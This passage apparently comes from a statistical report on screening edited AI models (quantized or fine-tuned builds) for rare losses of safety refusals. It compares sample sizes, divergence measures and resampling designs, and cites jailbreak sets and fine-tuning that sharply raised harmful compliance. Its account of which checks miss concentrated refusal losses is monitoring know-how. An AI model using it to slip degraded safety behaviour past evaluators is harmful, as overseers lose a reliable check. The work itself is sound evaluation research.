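| Net shift to detect | Churn 1.31% (same model, run again) | Churn 4.45% (8-bit weights) | Churn 12.63% (4-bit weights) |
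|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 1,030 | 3,490 | 9,910 |
| 0.3 points | 11,400 | 38,800 | 110,000 |
| 0.1 points | 103,000 | 349,000 | 991,000 |

One of their headline results is that they can attribute an accuracy drop of 0.3% to real degradation. Their example is a 70-billion-parameter model with a compressed key–value cache, tested on 20,282 questions with 4.18% churn. By the normal approximation, their one-sided pooled test would detect a true drop of that size only about 65% of the time. The drop they found is therefore reasonable evidence of degradation, but a similar test that found no significant drop would be weak evidence against a true drop of 0.3%.

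Small screens also exaggerate the shifts they find. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) simulated McNemar's test for a two-point difference in accuracy. With 500 questions, the test had about 25% power, and the differences that reached significance averaged 1.9 times the true difference. With 2,000 questions, power was nearly 80% and the average fell to 1.1 times the true difference. The paper notes that 500 questions would be enough if the two models agreed on 97.5% of them, and the formula gives 490 for that case.

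#### Where the formula goes wrong

The formula relies on a normal approximation, which is poor when there are only a few disagreements, as when there is no other churn. In that case, the exact two-sided test can reach significance only with at least six changes, all in the same direction, because five would all go the same way by chance 6.25% of the time. Getting six or more with 80% probability requires an average of 7.9 changes, or about 7,900 prompts at a Δ of 0.1%. The formula's figure of 7,850 happens to be nearly right.

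*The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) recommends the mid-p test because the exact test is overly conservative. The mid-p test subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact p-value. Five changes in one direction are then enough, and the number of prompts needed falls from about 7,900 to about 6,700.

Standard sample-size software can lead to a more serious mistake. Many calculators assume that two separate groups answer the questions, and users then multiply the result by one minus the correlation to allow for pairing. Kotawala shows that this method gives about half the correct number with three of five common tools. For accuracies of 65% and 60% and a correlation of 0.3, it gives 515 questions with those three tools, but the correct number is 1,028.

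The formula also assumes that prompts are independent. Kotawala examined nine pairs of neighbouring models on a leaderboard of 12,032 questions. Four pairs had too few questions for the gap between the models, and the number rose to six after Kotawala allowed for similarity among questions on the same subject. The two additional pairs, which had seemed to have plenty of questions, needed more than three times as many as the benchmark contains.

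Finally, the sample size depends on c, which the tester usually doesn't know before running the screen. Clinical trials have the same problem. *Blinded sample size review for McNemar's test* (2026) describes counting the disagreements partway through, without looking at their direction, and revising the sample size. Suppose a tester expects 4% churn and wants to detect a one-point shift, which takes 3,140 prompts. If the first 500 prompts produce 50 disagreements, churn is closer to 10%, and the tester should plan for about 7,850 prompts.

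#### Showing that there is no shift

Singh points out that a tester who finds no significant difference needs a different test to claim that the edit is harmless. The tester has to set a margin in advance and show that the shift is smaller than that margin. If the true shift is zero, 80% power requires about 8.56 × c/m² prompts, where m is the margin. Singh's formula uses 6.18 instead of 8.56, which gives only about 60% power, because the test has to rule out shifts larger than the margin in both directions.

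Singh calculated the churn, c, for 1,707 published comparisons between a compressed model and its original. The median was 12%. At that level, a margin of two points requires about 2,570 questions, although Singh gives 1,855. The difficulty of the questions affects this number only by changing how much the models disagree. GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, requires about 1,040 questions at the median churn for that benchmark, while the easier and broader MMLU requires about 3,000.

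A rare shift may be much smaller than two percentage points, though. With the same 12% churn, it would take about 1.03 million prompts to show that a shift is below 0.1 points. Most teams therefore can't detect or rule out a shift of this size by comparing overall rates.

### A shift confined to one group of prompts

The 4-bit Llama build in Kaya's free-start test shows that the number of prompts needed depends heavily on where they come from. Of the 400 jailbreak prompts, 54 changed in one direction and 13 in the other, which gives 16.75% churn and a net shift of 10.25 points. The formula gives 7.85 × 0.1675 / 0.1025², or about 125 prompts. A tester who already had a list of such jailbreaks could have detected the shift with about a third as many prompts as Kaya used.

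Suppose instead that the tester samples from ordinary traffic, and that these jailbreaks make up 1% of it (an assumed figure). If the labels never change on the other 99%, churn (c) and net shift (Δ) both fall by a factor of 100. The formula divides c by the square of Δ, so the number of prompts required rises by a factor of 100, to about 12,500. On average, 125 of these are jailbreaks, as many as before, and the other 12,375 do not help detect the change.

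If the other prompts have 10% churn (also assumed), the number of prompts needed rises to about 750,000, because changes on the other prompts hide the imbalance among the jailbreaks. The 750,000 prompts contain about 7,500 jailbreaks, 60 times as many as the tester would need if they kept the jailbreaks separate.

| Prompts drawn from | Churn | Net shift | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks only | 16.75% | 10.25 points | 125 |
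| Traffic, no churn elsewhere | 0.17% | 0.10 points | 12,500 |
| Traffic, 10% churn elsewhere | 10.1% | 0.10 points | 750,000 |

If a change affects only a group of prompts that makes up a share g of traffic, sampling from all traffic instead of only that group multiplies the number of prompts needed by 1/g when the unaffected prompts are stable. When the unaffected prompts have churn of their own and g is small, the multiplier grows as 1/g², so halving the group's share quadruples the number of prompts needed.

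A tester could recover most of the loss by sampling prompts from traffic but analysing jailbreaks separately. The tester would still have to collect about 12,500 prompts to get 125 jailbreaks, unless they can recognise jailbreaks before running the models. They also have to know which group to separate, and if they check many groups, they have to correct for the number of checks.

The estimate of 125 prompts is also somewhat optimistic, because it is based on the measured shift and the true shift may be smaller. If the true shift were 6.2 points, the lower end of the 95% interval, and the churn were the same, the tester would need about 340 prompts.

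### Resampling the prompts that disagree

When the tester doesn't know which prompts are affected, a second round of twenty replies per prompt from each model can separate most of the random variation from the effect of the edit. If both models refuse a prompt about half the time, both will give a mixture of replies. If the edit has removed a firm refusal, the original model will keep refusing and the edited model will mostly comply. A single reply from each model isn't enough to distinguish these cases.

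Suppose the edit lowers the probability of refusal from 0.99 to 0.20 on 0.1% of prompts and changes nothing on the rest. Because the models sample their replies, 10% of those unaffected prompts still get different labels.

First, each model replies once to 3,000 random prompts, for a total of 6,000 replies. On an affected prompt, the labels differ with probability 0.99 × 0.80 + 0.01 × 0.20, so d is 0.794. The chance that at least one affected prompt shows a disagreement is 1 − (1 − 0.000794)^3,000, or 90.8%. The tester now has about 300 disagreements, two or three of which come from affected prompts.

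The tester then collects 20 new replies from each model to each of the 300 prompts, which adds 12,000 replies for a total of 18,000. For each prompt, Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a difference in refusals at least as large as the one observed if both models were equally likely to refuse. Since there are 300 tests, the tester raises an alarm only if at least one of these probabilities is below 0.05/300, or about 0.00017. If the original model refuses a prompt all 20 times, that prompt raises the alarm only if the edited model refuses it nine times or fewer.

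An affected prompt that reaches the second stage passes about 99% of the time. The whole procedure therefore detects the shift about 90.5% of the time, compared with 90.8% for the first stage alone. Detecting the same shift with 80% power would instead take about 1.26 million prompts, or 2.5 million replies, according to the formula for the net shift.

#### Checking the false-alarm rate

Dividing 5% by the number of tests is safe here because the chance of at least one false alarm can't exceed the sum of the individual chances. This holds even though the first stage determines the number of tests, provided that the second stage uses only new replies. The tester selected these prompts because the first pair of replies disagreed, so reusing that pair would bias every comparison.

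Fisher's test is conservative with small counts, so the chance of any false alarm is below 5% in practice. It is about 1.5% if all 300 prompts are evenly split in both models.

The more serious risk is that "no change" is the wrong standard. A null build, such as an 8-bit copy, may slightly raise the probability of refusal on many prompts and slightly lower it on many others. Suppose the probability shifts by ten points on all 300 prompts, from 45% to 55% or the reverse. The chance that at least one prompt passes the threshold is then about 8%. If the shift is twenty points, from 40% to 60% or the reverse, the chance rises to about 49%. These differences would be real, but the tester had decided to tolerate them. The tester can find out how common they are by putting a null build through both stages.

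#### What the example depends on

The second stage works only if the models sample their replies. Under greedy decoding, twenty repeats would usually all give the same reply, and every disagreement would look like a firm change. However, Kaya reports that sampling changes even more labels. If churn were 25%, there would be about 750 disagreements to resample and the total would rise to 36,000 replies, although the chance of detection would stay at about 90%.

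The change on each affected prompt also has to be large. If the refusal rate fell only from 0.99 to 0.70, an affected prompt would show a disagreement 30% of the time, so the first stage would have about a 60% chance of catching at least one. Twenty replies would then almost never be enough to pass the threshold. For a similar chance of detection, the tester would need about 10,000 prompts in the first stage and about 70 replies per model in the second.

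Resampling doesn't remove a judge's systematic mistakes. If the edited model phrases its refusals to a prompt in a way that the judge misclassifies as compliance, the judge may misclassify most of the twenty replies. But very few prompts should pass the threshold, so a person can read all the replies to those that do.

A confirmed prompt is evidence that the edit changed behaviour on that prompt, but it is weak evidence about the overall refusal rate. If two of 3,000 prompts are confirmed, the estimated share of affected prompts is 0.07%, with a 95% interval from about 0.01% to 0.24%. The edit may also have added refusals on other prompts. A shift that lowers the refusal rate by 0.1 percentage points on every prompt would go unnoticed, because no single prompt would stand out.

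*Position* (2025), which argues that evaluations need a theory of capability, proposes a two-stage method with a different purpose. It asks every question a few times, then divides the remaining budget among the questions in proportion to how much the answers to each one vary. This is a good way to estimate an average score, but if used to find lost refusals, it would spend most of the budget on prompts that both models refuse about half the time, where variation is greatest and a change matters least.

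The method in *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) also keeps sampling where uncertainty is high and stops once an estimate is precise enough. In nine settings, each with 200 questions and ten planned rounds, it removed 57% to 97% of the planned trials and reached equivalent overall conclusions. It is more cautious about stopping when success rates approach zero, so that it doesn't miss a rare success. A similar rule could reduce the number of samples in the second stage by dropping a prompt once both models have given mixed replies, but the tester would need to recalculate the false-alarm rate.

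### One reply to many prompts, or many replies to few

The first stage in the example uses only one reply per model for each prompt. The same number of replies could instead come from fewer prompts, each asked several times. The table compares these options for 3,000 replies per model and a π of 0.1%, counting a prompt as changed if the two replies in any of its pairs get different labels.

| Replies per prompt | Prompts | Chance of a visible change, d = 0.794 | Chance of a visible change, d = 0.05 |
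|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | 90.8% | 13.9% |
| 5 | 600 | 45.1% | 12.7% |
| 20 | 150 | 13.9% | 9.2% |

One reply per prompt is best in both columns. With M replies per prompt, the chance of exposing an affected prompt is 1 − (1 − d)^M, which is never more than M times d. For the same total number of replies, the extra replies per prompt can therefore at best make up for using M times fewer prompts. Repeating a prompt is almost as good as drawing a new one when d is small, because the first reply usually misses the change. When d is large, a second reply to an affected prompt is mostly redundant because the first has usually exposed the change already.

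For a fixed total number of replies, sampling one reply per prompt also gives the most precise estimate of an average. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) splits the variance of an estimate into differences between prompts (V_between) and differences between replies to the same prompt (V_within). With T replies in total and M replies per prompt, the variance is (M × V_between + V_within)/T, which increases with M as long as prompts differ at all.

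In practice, differences between prompts are often large. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) analysed results on MMLU and found that differences between questions were the largest source of variation. In one version of the analysis, they accounted for 71.4% of the variation, compared with 6.1% for prompt wording.

Extra replies become worthwhile when good prompts are scarce. Logged customer requests cost almost nothing, but a harmful request that an expert has to write may cost far more than the replies to it. With a d of 0.794, asking each prompt twice exposes more affected prompts for the same money once a new prompt costs about as much as four pairs of replies. A tester who has used every available prompt must either repeat prompts or write new ones. In the MMLU study, the error of the one-reply strategy stopped falling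 once all the questions had been used.

Some quantities need repeated replies to the same prompt, even when new prompts are easy to get. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) estimates a quantity whose noise has two parts, the first inversely proportional to the number of repeats and the second to its square. On a fixed budget, more repeats mean fewer prompts, which exactly cancels the gain on the first part but not on the second. The best design can therefore use several replies per prompt. Checking whether a particular disagreement is real also takes repeats, which is why the second stage uses twenty replies where the first uses one.

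## Mean, reverse, worst-case and prompt-conditioned divergence

Most of the 18,000 replies in the two-stage screen went on finding out how likely each model was to refuse. A tester who has both models' token probabilities can often read this directly, and then has to decide how to combine the differences on thousands of prompts into one result. The same example works for comparing the options. An edit lowers the probability of refusal from 0.99 to 0.20 on 0.1% of prompts and changes nothing on the others. If a reply is either a refusal or compliance, forward KL on an affected prompt is

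0.99 × ln(0.99/0.20) + 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.80) = 1.54 nats,

and reverse KL, which swaps the two models, is

0.20 × ln(0.20/0.99) + 0.80 × ln(0.80/0.01) = 3.19 nats.

Both values are large. The earlier example, in which refusal fell from 99% to 90%, gave 0.071.

### Averaging over prompts

Over all prompts, forward KL averages 0.0015 nats and reverse KL 0.0032. Suppose a team passes any build whose mean KL is below 0.01, the level at which six quantized models kept their baseline accuracy. This build's mean over all prompts is below that limit, so testing more prompts makes it more likely to pass. In a set of 100, one affected prompt would raise mean forward KL to 0.0154 and fail the build, but only 9.5% of such sets contain an affected prompt. A set of 1,000 would need at least seven affected prompts to fail the build. The expected number is one, and fewer than one set in 10,000 would contain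 seven or more. The edit would have to affect 0.65% of prompts for the true mean to reach the limit.

A low mean KL limits how far the average rate of any behaviour can move. Pinsker's inequality limits the total variation distance between two distributions to √(KL/2), and the same limit holds for the averages over prompts. If the mean KL of whole replies is 0.01, the rate of any behaviour can have moved by at most 7.1 percentage points. To guarantee a shift of less than 0.1 points, a team would need a mean KL below 0.000002.

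A low mean guarantees nothing about the worst case. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* for reinforcement learning, where the software that generates replies and the software that trains on them can disagree slightly about token probabilities. In their proof, KL is 1 in a context that occurs with probability p and zero in all others. The mean is therefore p, which can be arbitrarily small, while the maximum is still 1. The lost refusals in the example have the same structure.

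### Averaging over tokens

People usually report KL per token, which dilutes a rare shift further. The chain rule splits the KL of a whole reply into a sum over token positions:

KL(P||Q) at x = Σ over positions t of the average, over openings that P writes, of KL(P's next token || Q's next token).

Suppose the two models differ only in whether they open with a refusal, and continue identically from any given opening. The first token then contributes all 1.54 nats. Assuming replies are 500 tokens long, KL per token is 0.0031 nats on affected prompts and 0.0000031 over all prompts. Felicio's 4-bit builds had a median KL of 0.108 nats per token, about 35,000 times the all-prompts figure, so mean KL would not distinguish the lost refusals from the ordinary effects of rounding.

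The mean also depends on the order of averaging, because refusals are often short. If the original model's refusals take 50 tokens and its other replies take 500, pooling all tokens gives 0.0000031 again, while averaging within each reply and then across replies gives 0.000031. Both are far below a pass mark of 0.01, but two teams could report figures that differ tenfold for the same pair of models.

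Real edits can be nearly this concentrated. *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, 2026) compared a 32-billion-parameter model with versions of it trained by reinforcement learning, measuring divergence at each token of the trained models' answers to competition mathematics problems. Divergence was close to zero at more than 83% of token positions for one training method and more than 98% for another. The few remaining positions mattered a great deal to accuracy, since replacing a small fraction of the original model's tokens with a trained model's as it wrote its answers progressively recovered the gain from training. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given answers, changed many more positions, so averaging over tokens hides some kinds of edit more than others.

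### Pooling replies without their prompts

A tester might also pool each model's replies across all prompts and compare the two pools, but this is much worse at detecting the edit. Suppose the original refuses 10% of all prompts. The edit lowers the overall refusal rate by 0.79 × 0.1%, or 0.079 percentage points, to 9.921%. The KL between those two rates is 0.0000035, about 440 times smaller than the mean of the per-prompt values.

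For a small change Δ in a rate r, KL is approximately Δ²/(2r(1 − r)), and Δ is proportional to π. The pooled KL is therefore proportional to π², whereas the mean of the per-prompt KLs is proportional to π. If the edit affected 0.01% of prompts instead of 0.1%, the mean would fall tenfold and the pooled KL a hundredfold. The pooled KL falls faster because the pooled outputs already contained plenty of compliance before the edit. An edit that introduces something no prompt produced before, such as replies in a language the original never used, avoids most of this extra loss.

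### Which direction to measure

Forward KL weights each reply by how often the original gives it, and reverse KL by how often the edited model does. Suppose a behaviour's probability rises from one in a million to 1%. Then

forward KL = 0.000001 × ln(0.000001/0.01) + 0.999999 × ln(0.999999/0.99) = 0.010,

reverse KL = 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.000001) + 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.999999) = 0.082.

Forward KL hardly depends on how unusual the behaviour was before the change. If the original model gave the behaviour a probability of one in a billion, forward KL would still be 0.010, while reverse KL would rise to 0.15. A behaviour that went from impossible to 10% of replies would add only 0.105 to forward KL.

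In the refusal example, reverse KL is larger mainly because compliance rises from 1% to 80%. When an edit removes a behaviour, forward KL is larger instead. If the original model adds a certain warning to 1% of its replies and the edited model adds it to one in a million, forward KL is 0.082 and reverse KL is 0.010. A tester who worries about both kinds of change should compute both directions.

The Jensen–Shannon divergence doesn't require choosing a direction. It compares each model with the average of the two and averages the results. It is defined even when one model gives a token zero probability, as happens when an API returns only the most likely tokens. It also can't exceed ln 2, or 0.693, so extreme values don't dominate the summary, which is partly why the Qwen Pilot Team used it. But a tester looking for rare shifts wants extreme values to dominate. In the refusal example, the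 divergence is 0.40 on an affected prompt, but the mean over all prompts is only 0.0004. Even the most drastic change to 0.1% of prompts couldn't raise the mean above 0.0007.

### A large value is not always easy to estimate

The figures above assume that the tester knows the probabilities of refusal and compliance. If the tester has to sample replies instead, the result depends on which model wrote them. For the behaviour that rises from one in a million to 1%, the chance that it appears at all in 1,000 replies from the original model is 0.1%. From these samples, the tester can learn only that the edited model gives ordinary replies about 1% less probability, a log ratio of 0.01, and can't tell where the missing 1% went. The edit also changes wording, which makes the log ratio vary from reply to reply. If its standard deviation is 1 nat (assumed), the tester needs about 78,500 replies to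 detect an extra 0.01 with 80% power.

Replies from the edited model are far more useful here. A sample of 299 replies has a 95% chance of including the new behaviour, and each reply that shows it has a log ratio of 9.2 nats. The tester can sort the replies by log ratio and read the top few, without a precise estimate of the divergence. That estimate would be poor, because 37% of 100-reply samples don't contain the behaviour and give a slightly negative estimate of the reverse KL.

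Full token probabilities remove the need for some of this sampling. If the behaviour starts at the reply's first token, running each model once on the prompt gives the behaviour's probability without generating a reply. If it starts 200 tokens in, as when a model writing a program adds an unsafe command, the tester still has to sample replies that reach that point. The estimator of Amini and colleagues uses Rao–Blackwellization, a standard statistical technique that replaces a random quantity with its exact average given part of the observed data. The estimator still needs sampled replies for the text before each token.

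Knowing more about the replies to each prompt does not remove the error from sampling prompts. Suppose the tester knows both models' refusal probabilities exactly on 1,000 random prompts. In the refusal example, 37% of such sets contain no affected prompt, so their mean KL is exactly zero. The standard error of the mean is 0.0015, as large as the mean itself. The limit on power derived above applies here and to every other measure in this section.

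### The largest value and the upper percentiles

Since averaging hides a rare shift, an alternative is to take the largest KL across the prompts. In the refusal example, a set of 3,000 prompts has a 95% chance of including an affected prompt, and if it does, the largest KL is 1.54 instead of roughly zero.

The largest divergence in a sample of n prompts is only a lower bound on the largest divergence over all prompts. However, by the rule of three, the tester can be 95% confident that at most about 3/n of all prompts exceed the observed maximum. After 1,000 prompts this limit is 0.3%, which is three times the share of affected prompts in the example.

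The other difficulty is knowing how large a maximum is normal. A harmless edit also produces a few large values, and the largest tends to grow with the number of prompts. Suppose a null build has a KL above 1.54 on one prompt in 10,000 (an assumed rate). A test of 3,000 prompts would then have about a 26% chance of producing at least one such value.

One way to calibrate the test is to run the null build on 57,000 other prompts from the same distribution and raise an alarm if the edited model's maximum divergence on its 3,000 prompts exceeds the null build's maximum. If the edited model behaves like the null build, each of the 60,000 values is equally likely to be the largest, so the false-alarm rate is 5%. The test can detect the lost refusals only if the null build very rarely reaches 1.54 nats. If it exceeded that value on one prompt in 10,000, it would almost certainly do so somewhere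 in the 57,000, and the test would be nearly useless. Estimating KL from a few sampled replies makes this worse, because the prompt with the largest estimate is often the one with the largest error. Sampling new replies to that prompt will usually show whether the divergence is real.

An upper percentile is less sensitive than the maximum to one odd prompt. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) used both to compare small language models with "circuits", subsets of a model's components that researchers believe perform a particular task. On a task about which of two people receives an object, the mean KL divergence was 5.15 nats, the 99.99th percentile was 12.25 and the maximum was 14.64. The worst cases often involved romantic objects such as a kiss or a necklace, a context that the mean did not reveal.

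They also worked out how many inputs are needed to bound a percentile. With 1,049 independent inputs, the sixth-largest KL is above the true 99th percentile with 95% probability, so a tester can be 95% confident that at most 1% of inputs exceed it. But a shift that affects 0.1% of prompts leaves the 99th percentile almost unchanged. To detect it, the tester needs a percentile above the 99.9th, and bounding even the 99.9th with 99.9% confidence takes 31,236 inputs by the same method. The method requires independent inputs, so when uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso ran a million combinations of 1,000 inputs and 1,000 corrupted inputs, they conservatively treated them as 1,000 independent samples to judge how reliable their percentiles were.

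### A dial between the mean and the maximum

The Rényi divergence covers the range between an average and a maximum with one adjustable number, its order α:

D_α(P||Q) = 1/(α − 1) × ln Σ P(y)^α × Q(y)^(1−α).

At an order of 1 it equals KL, and at an order of infinity it equals the logarithm of the largest ratio P(y)/Q(y). *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (2012) proves that it never decreases as the order rises. To apply it to prompts and replies together, the tester computes D_α on each prompt, averages exp((α − 1) × D_α) over prompts, takes the logarithm and divides by α − 1. The exponential gives the affected prompts more weight. For the refusal example, the results are:

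| Order | P relative to Q | Q relative to P |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (KL) | 0.0015 | 0.0032 |
| 2 | 0.0039 | 0.061 |
| 5 | 0.12 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 3.6 |
| Infinity | 1.60 | 4.38 |

At order 5, the second column is far above any plausible pass mark, although only one prompt in 1,000 has changed. At infinite order, the values no longer depend on π. *Simulation of Random Variables under Rényi Divergence Measures of All Orders* (2018) defines a two-sided version that takes the larger of the two directions, and shows that at infinite order it limits how much the probability of any event can change. In the example, its infinite-order value is 4.38, the logarithm of 80, which matches the 80-fold increase in the probability of compliance on an affected prompt.

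These are true values, but a tester has only estimates. In the second column at order 5, an affected prompt adds about 33 million to the sum the tester averages, while an unaffected one adds 1. The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on whether the sample includes an affected prompt, as the maximum does.

High orders also work badly on whole replies. If an edit makes each token of a 500-token reply 10% more likely, the reply's log ratio is 48 nats, even if neither model would write it in practice. The tester should therefore apply high orders to a few categories, such as refusal and compliance, or to the first tokens.

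### Many weak signals

The maximum works when the model's behaviour has changed a lot on at least one prompt. An edit may instead weaken refusals slightly on a few percent of prompts, so no single prompt stands out and the average barely moves. Higher criticism is a test designed for such changes. The name comes from the statistician John Tukey, who told a story about a young scientist who runs 250 tests and finds 11 significant at the 5% level, when chance alone would produce 12.5 on average.

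Tukey's score is the observed share of significant tests minus the expected share, divided by its standard error, and here it is −0.43. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, calculate this score at every significance level up to some limit and take the highest. If the N p-values in ascending order are p₁, p₂ and so on, the statistic is

the largest value of √N × (i/N − pᵢ) / √(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)).

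Higher criticism looks for an excess of small p-values without requiring any one of them to be extreme. A later review, *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (Donoho and Jin, 2015), recommends ignoring p-values below 1/N, where N is the number of tests, because the smallest ones make the score erratic. In the review's simulations of this modified score, the threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate was 3.17 for 1,000 tests and 3.30 for 125,000.

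One of their simulated cases has a million tests, 0.1% of which have scores raised by two standard deviations. Higher criticism clearly distinguished this case from the one with no effects. A test on the average score would detect the effects about 64% of the time, and a test on the largest score about 39% (both calculated for this report, at a 5% false-alarm rate).

For a screen, suppose that each model gives 20 replies to each of 1,000 prompts, and that the edit lowers the probability of refusal from 0.99 to 0.70 on 30 of the prompts. If the original refuses a prompt all 20 times and the edited model refuses it 14 times, Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.01, which is unremarkable among 1,000 tests. For a single prompt to be significant after correction for 1,000 tests, the edited model would have to refuse it eight times or fewer, and the chance that any of the 30 meets that threshold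 is about 12%. But about 15 of the 30 should have p-values of 0.01 or less. If chance adds another ten, the total is 25 instead of the expected ten, which gives a score of about 4.8.

The expected number of ten small p-values is too high for prompts that both models firmly refuse. If both refuse a prompt every time, its p-value is 1, so chance will produce far fewer than ten small ones. If chance produced none, the 15 real ones would give a score of only 1.6 and raise no alarm. The tester can instead compare the score with scores from shuffled replies. For each prompt, they mix the 40 replies and split them at random into two groups of 20. They then recompute the score, and repeat the whole process many times. Donoho and Jin did something similar with gene measurements from leukaemia patients and got a p-value of about 0.01, where the theoretical distribution had given 0.00005. Shuffling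 tests whether the models are identical, so a tester who wants to tolerate ordinary differences also needs a null build.

In their theory, higher criticism can detect weaker effects than the maximum when between about N^(1/4) and N^(1/2) of the N prompts are affected. When fewer are affected, the maximum is as good. For 10,000 prompts, these limits are 10 and 100. The theory assumes independent, normally distributed scores and very large N, so the limits are only a guide.

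### Harmful prompts and first tokens

A tester who suspects a group of prompts can average the divergence over that group alone. Suppose that all the affected prompts in the refusal example are harmful requests, and that harmful requests make up 1% of traffic. The edit then affects 10% of harmful requests, and the mean forward KL over them is 0.154, above a pass mark of 0.01. A sample of 29 harmful requests has a 95% chance of including an affected one. If the tester also measures only the first token, the mean divergence is 50,000 times the average over all prompts and tokens.

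Measurements from 2026 suggest both restrictions are often sensible. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) used only harmless examples to steer models to be more compliant or to answer in JSON, then measured KL between the original and steered models at each token of existing replies. KL was largest in the first few tokens, especially on harmful prompts, and soon levelled off. Fine-tuning on harmless-looking examples can also change how a model answers harmful prompts. In *DataShield*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ranked such examples by how strongly they would push a model towards compliance. A Llama 3 model that initially complied with 12.75% of one set of harmful requests complied with 91% after fine-tuning on the 1,000 riskiest examples from the Dolly dataset, and with 2% after fine-tuning on the 1,000 safest instead.

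A change in token probabilities can also continue through the whole reply. *SAVeR²* (2026) describes a method for training models to reason about safety. It reports that KL from the model before this training stayed high throughout replies to safety prompts but was very low on general prompts. This change was deliberate, but the result suggests that an accidental one could also have little effect on replies to general prompts. *SAVeR²* and Xiong and colleagues show KL only as curves, so they are better evidence for the pattern than for any particular pass threshold.

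Measured KL depends on the reply text along which it is computed. Xiong and colleagues used 125 harmful replies written by a third model, Mistral-7B. This choice does not affect KL at the first token, because no reply text precedes it. At later positions, both models are continuing a harmful answer that the original model would probably have refused to start. Summing KL along these replies does not give the forward KL in the chain rule, which requires text from the original model.

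A higher KL on harmful prompts does not necessarily mean fewer refusals either. Suppose the original model opens 95% of its refusals with "I'm sorry" and 5% with "I can't", and the edit reverses these shares. The two models refuse equally often, yet KL is 2.65 nats, more than the 1.54 from losing most refusals. The tester can avoid this by adding up the probabilities of all openings that signal a refusal before computing KL. This grouping ignores changes within a group and keeps those between groups, so it can never increase KL. KL then falls to zero for the change of wording and stays at 1.54 for the lost refusals. This works only if the opening reliably predicts the rest of the reply.

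### When only text is available

Outsiders who see only text can use the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares samples through a similarity score. It is

the average similarity of two replies from P + the average similarity of two replies from Q − 2 × the average similarity of a reply from P and one from Q.

If the models are the same, all three averages are equal and the result is zero. The result is positive if replies from one model resemble each other more than they resemble the other model's. The similarity score Gao and colleagues recommend counts the positions at which two replies have the same token, and is zero if the replies answer different prompts. It can miss some differences, but it worked better on small samples than scores that can in theory detect any difference, such as exact matching, which fails because long replies are almost never identical.

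Comparing replies only within a prompt avoids the loss from pooling. Suppose the similarity score is 1 if two replies have the same label and 0 otherwise. In the refusal example, the MMD on an affected prompt is 2 × 0.79², or 1.25, and its mean over prompts is 0.00125. Comparing replies without regard to prompt would give 0.0000012. But MMD is poor at detecting rare replies because it squares the change in probability. The behaviour that rises from one in a million to 1% of replies gives an MMD of only 0.0002, compared with a reverse KL of 0.082.

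Gao and colleagues measured their median power of 77.4% on 50-token continuations of Wikipedia text, with an average of ten samples per prompt. Power varied a lot between edits. APIs often return text without marking the tokens, and when the test compared characters instead, it had 100% power to distinguish the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 from a 4-bit build but only 7% power to distinguish it from an 8-bit build, barely above the 5% false-alarm rate. With Wikipedia prompts, the test also detected fine-tuning on computer code more than half the time after only 42 training steps. The test is therefore good at detecting that a model has changed, but a detection reveals little about which behaviour changed.

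They then tested 31 endpoints at nine companies that offered Llama models in summer 2024, and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had released. They counted an endpoint as different only if it differed from both the full-precision and the 16-bit version. The results also depended on the choice of prompts. Fireworks' eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 passed on Wikipedia text but failed on programming and chat prompts.

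The test is still unsuitable for a shift confined to a few prompts. It compares replies to the same prompt, so it needs several replies to each, and a fixed total of replies covers fewer prompts. If 0.1% of prompts are affected, a random sample of 25 has a 2.5% chance of including one, so the power can't exceed 7.5%, however many replies the tester collects to each prompt.

### Choosing a measure

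| Measure | Detects | Needs | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean forward KL | Broad changes; common behaviours that disappear | Token probabilities from both models, text from P | Large changes on few prompts; new behaviours |
| Mean reverse KL | Broad changes; new behaviours | Token probabilities from both models, text from Q | Large changes on few prompts; lost rare behaviours |
| Mean Jensen–Shannon divergence | Broad changes in either direction | Token probabilities, which may cover only the top tokens | Rare shifts, because each prompt adds at most 0.693 |
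| Largest KL or an upper percentile | Large changes on a few of the sampled prompts | Per-prompt KL and its usual extremes from a null build | Weak changes; any percentile below 1 − π misses the shift |
| High-order Rényi divergence | Much the same as the largest KL | Probabilities of a few categories or first tokens | Weak changes; unreliable on whole replies |
| Higher criticism | Weak changes on several prompts | A calibrated p-value for each prompt | One or two weakly affected prompts |
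| KL on a named group or first tokens | Shifts concentrated there | A group chosen in advance, and replies grouped by behaviour | Shifts elsewhere |
| MMD within prompts | Broad changes in wording | Text only, with several replies per prompt | Rare replies; shifts confined to few prompts |

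## Sampling prompts near the refusal boundary

Every measure in the table above fails if the sample contains no affected prompts, so at some point a tester gains more from better prompts than from a better statistic. In Srivastava's worst case, a hash function scatters the affected prompts, so the tester can't target them. Changes caused by compression seem easier to target. Kaya cites a 2026 study by Razan and Shivam in which 4-bit quantization broke the original model's weakest refusals. That suggests sampling more boundary prompts, on which the original model is about equally likely to refuse or comply.

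Sampling prompts near the refusal boundary can help detect a change for two unrelated reasons. The change may affect more of the sampled prompts, and a slight shift in the model's tendency to refuse changes more of the labels on each prompt.

### More affected prompts in the sample

Suppose that 0.1% of prompts in traffic are affected, and that a tester has a pool of boundary prompts of which 5% are affected (both figures are assumed). Suppose also that labels always change on affected prompts and never change on others. Finding a change with 95% probability then takes 2,995 prompts from traffic. If the tester draws 90% of prompts from the pool and 10% from traffic, the affected share of the mixture is

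0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0451,

and 65 prompts are enough.

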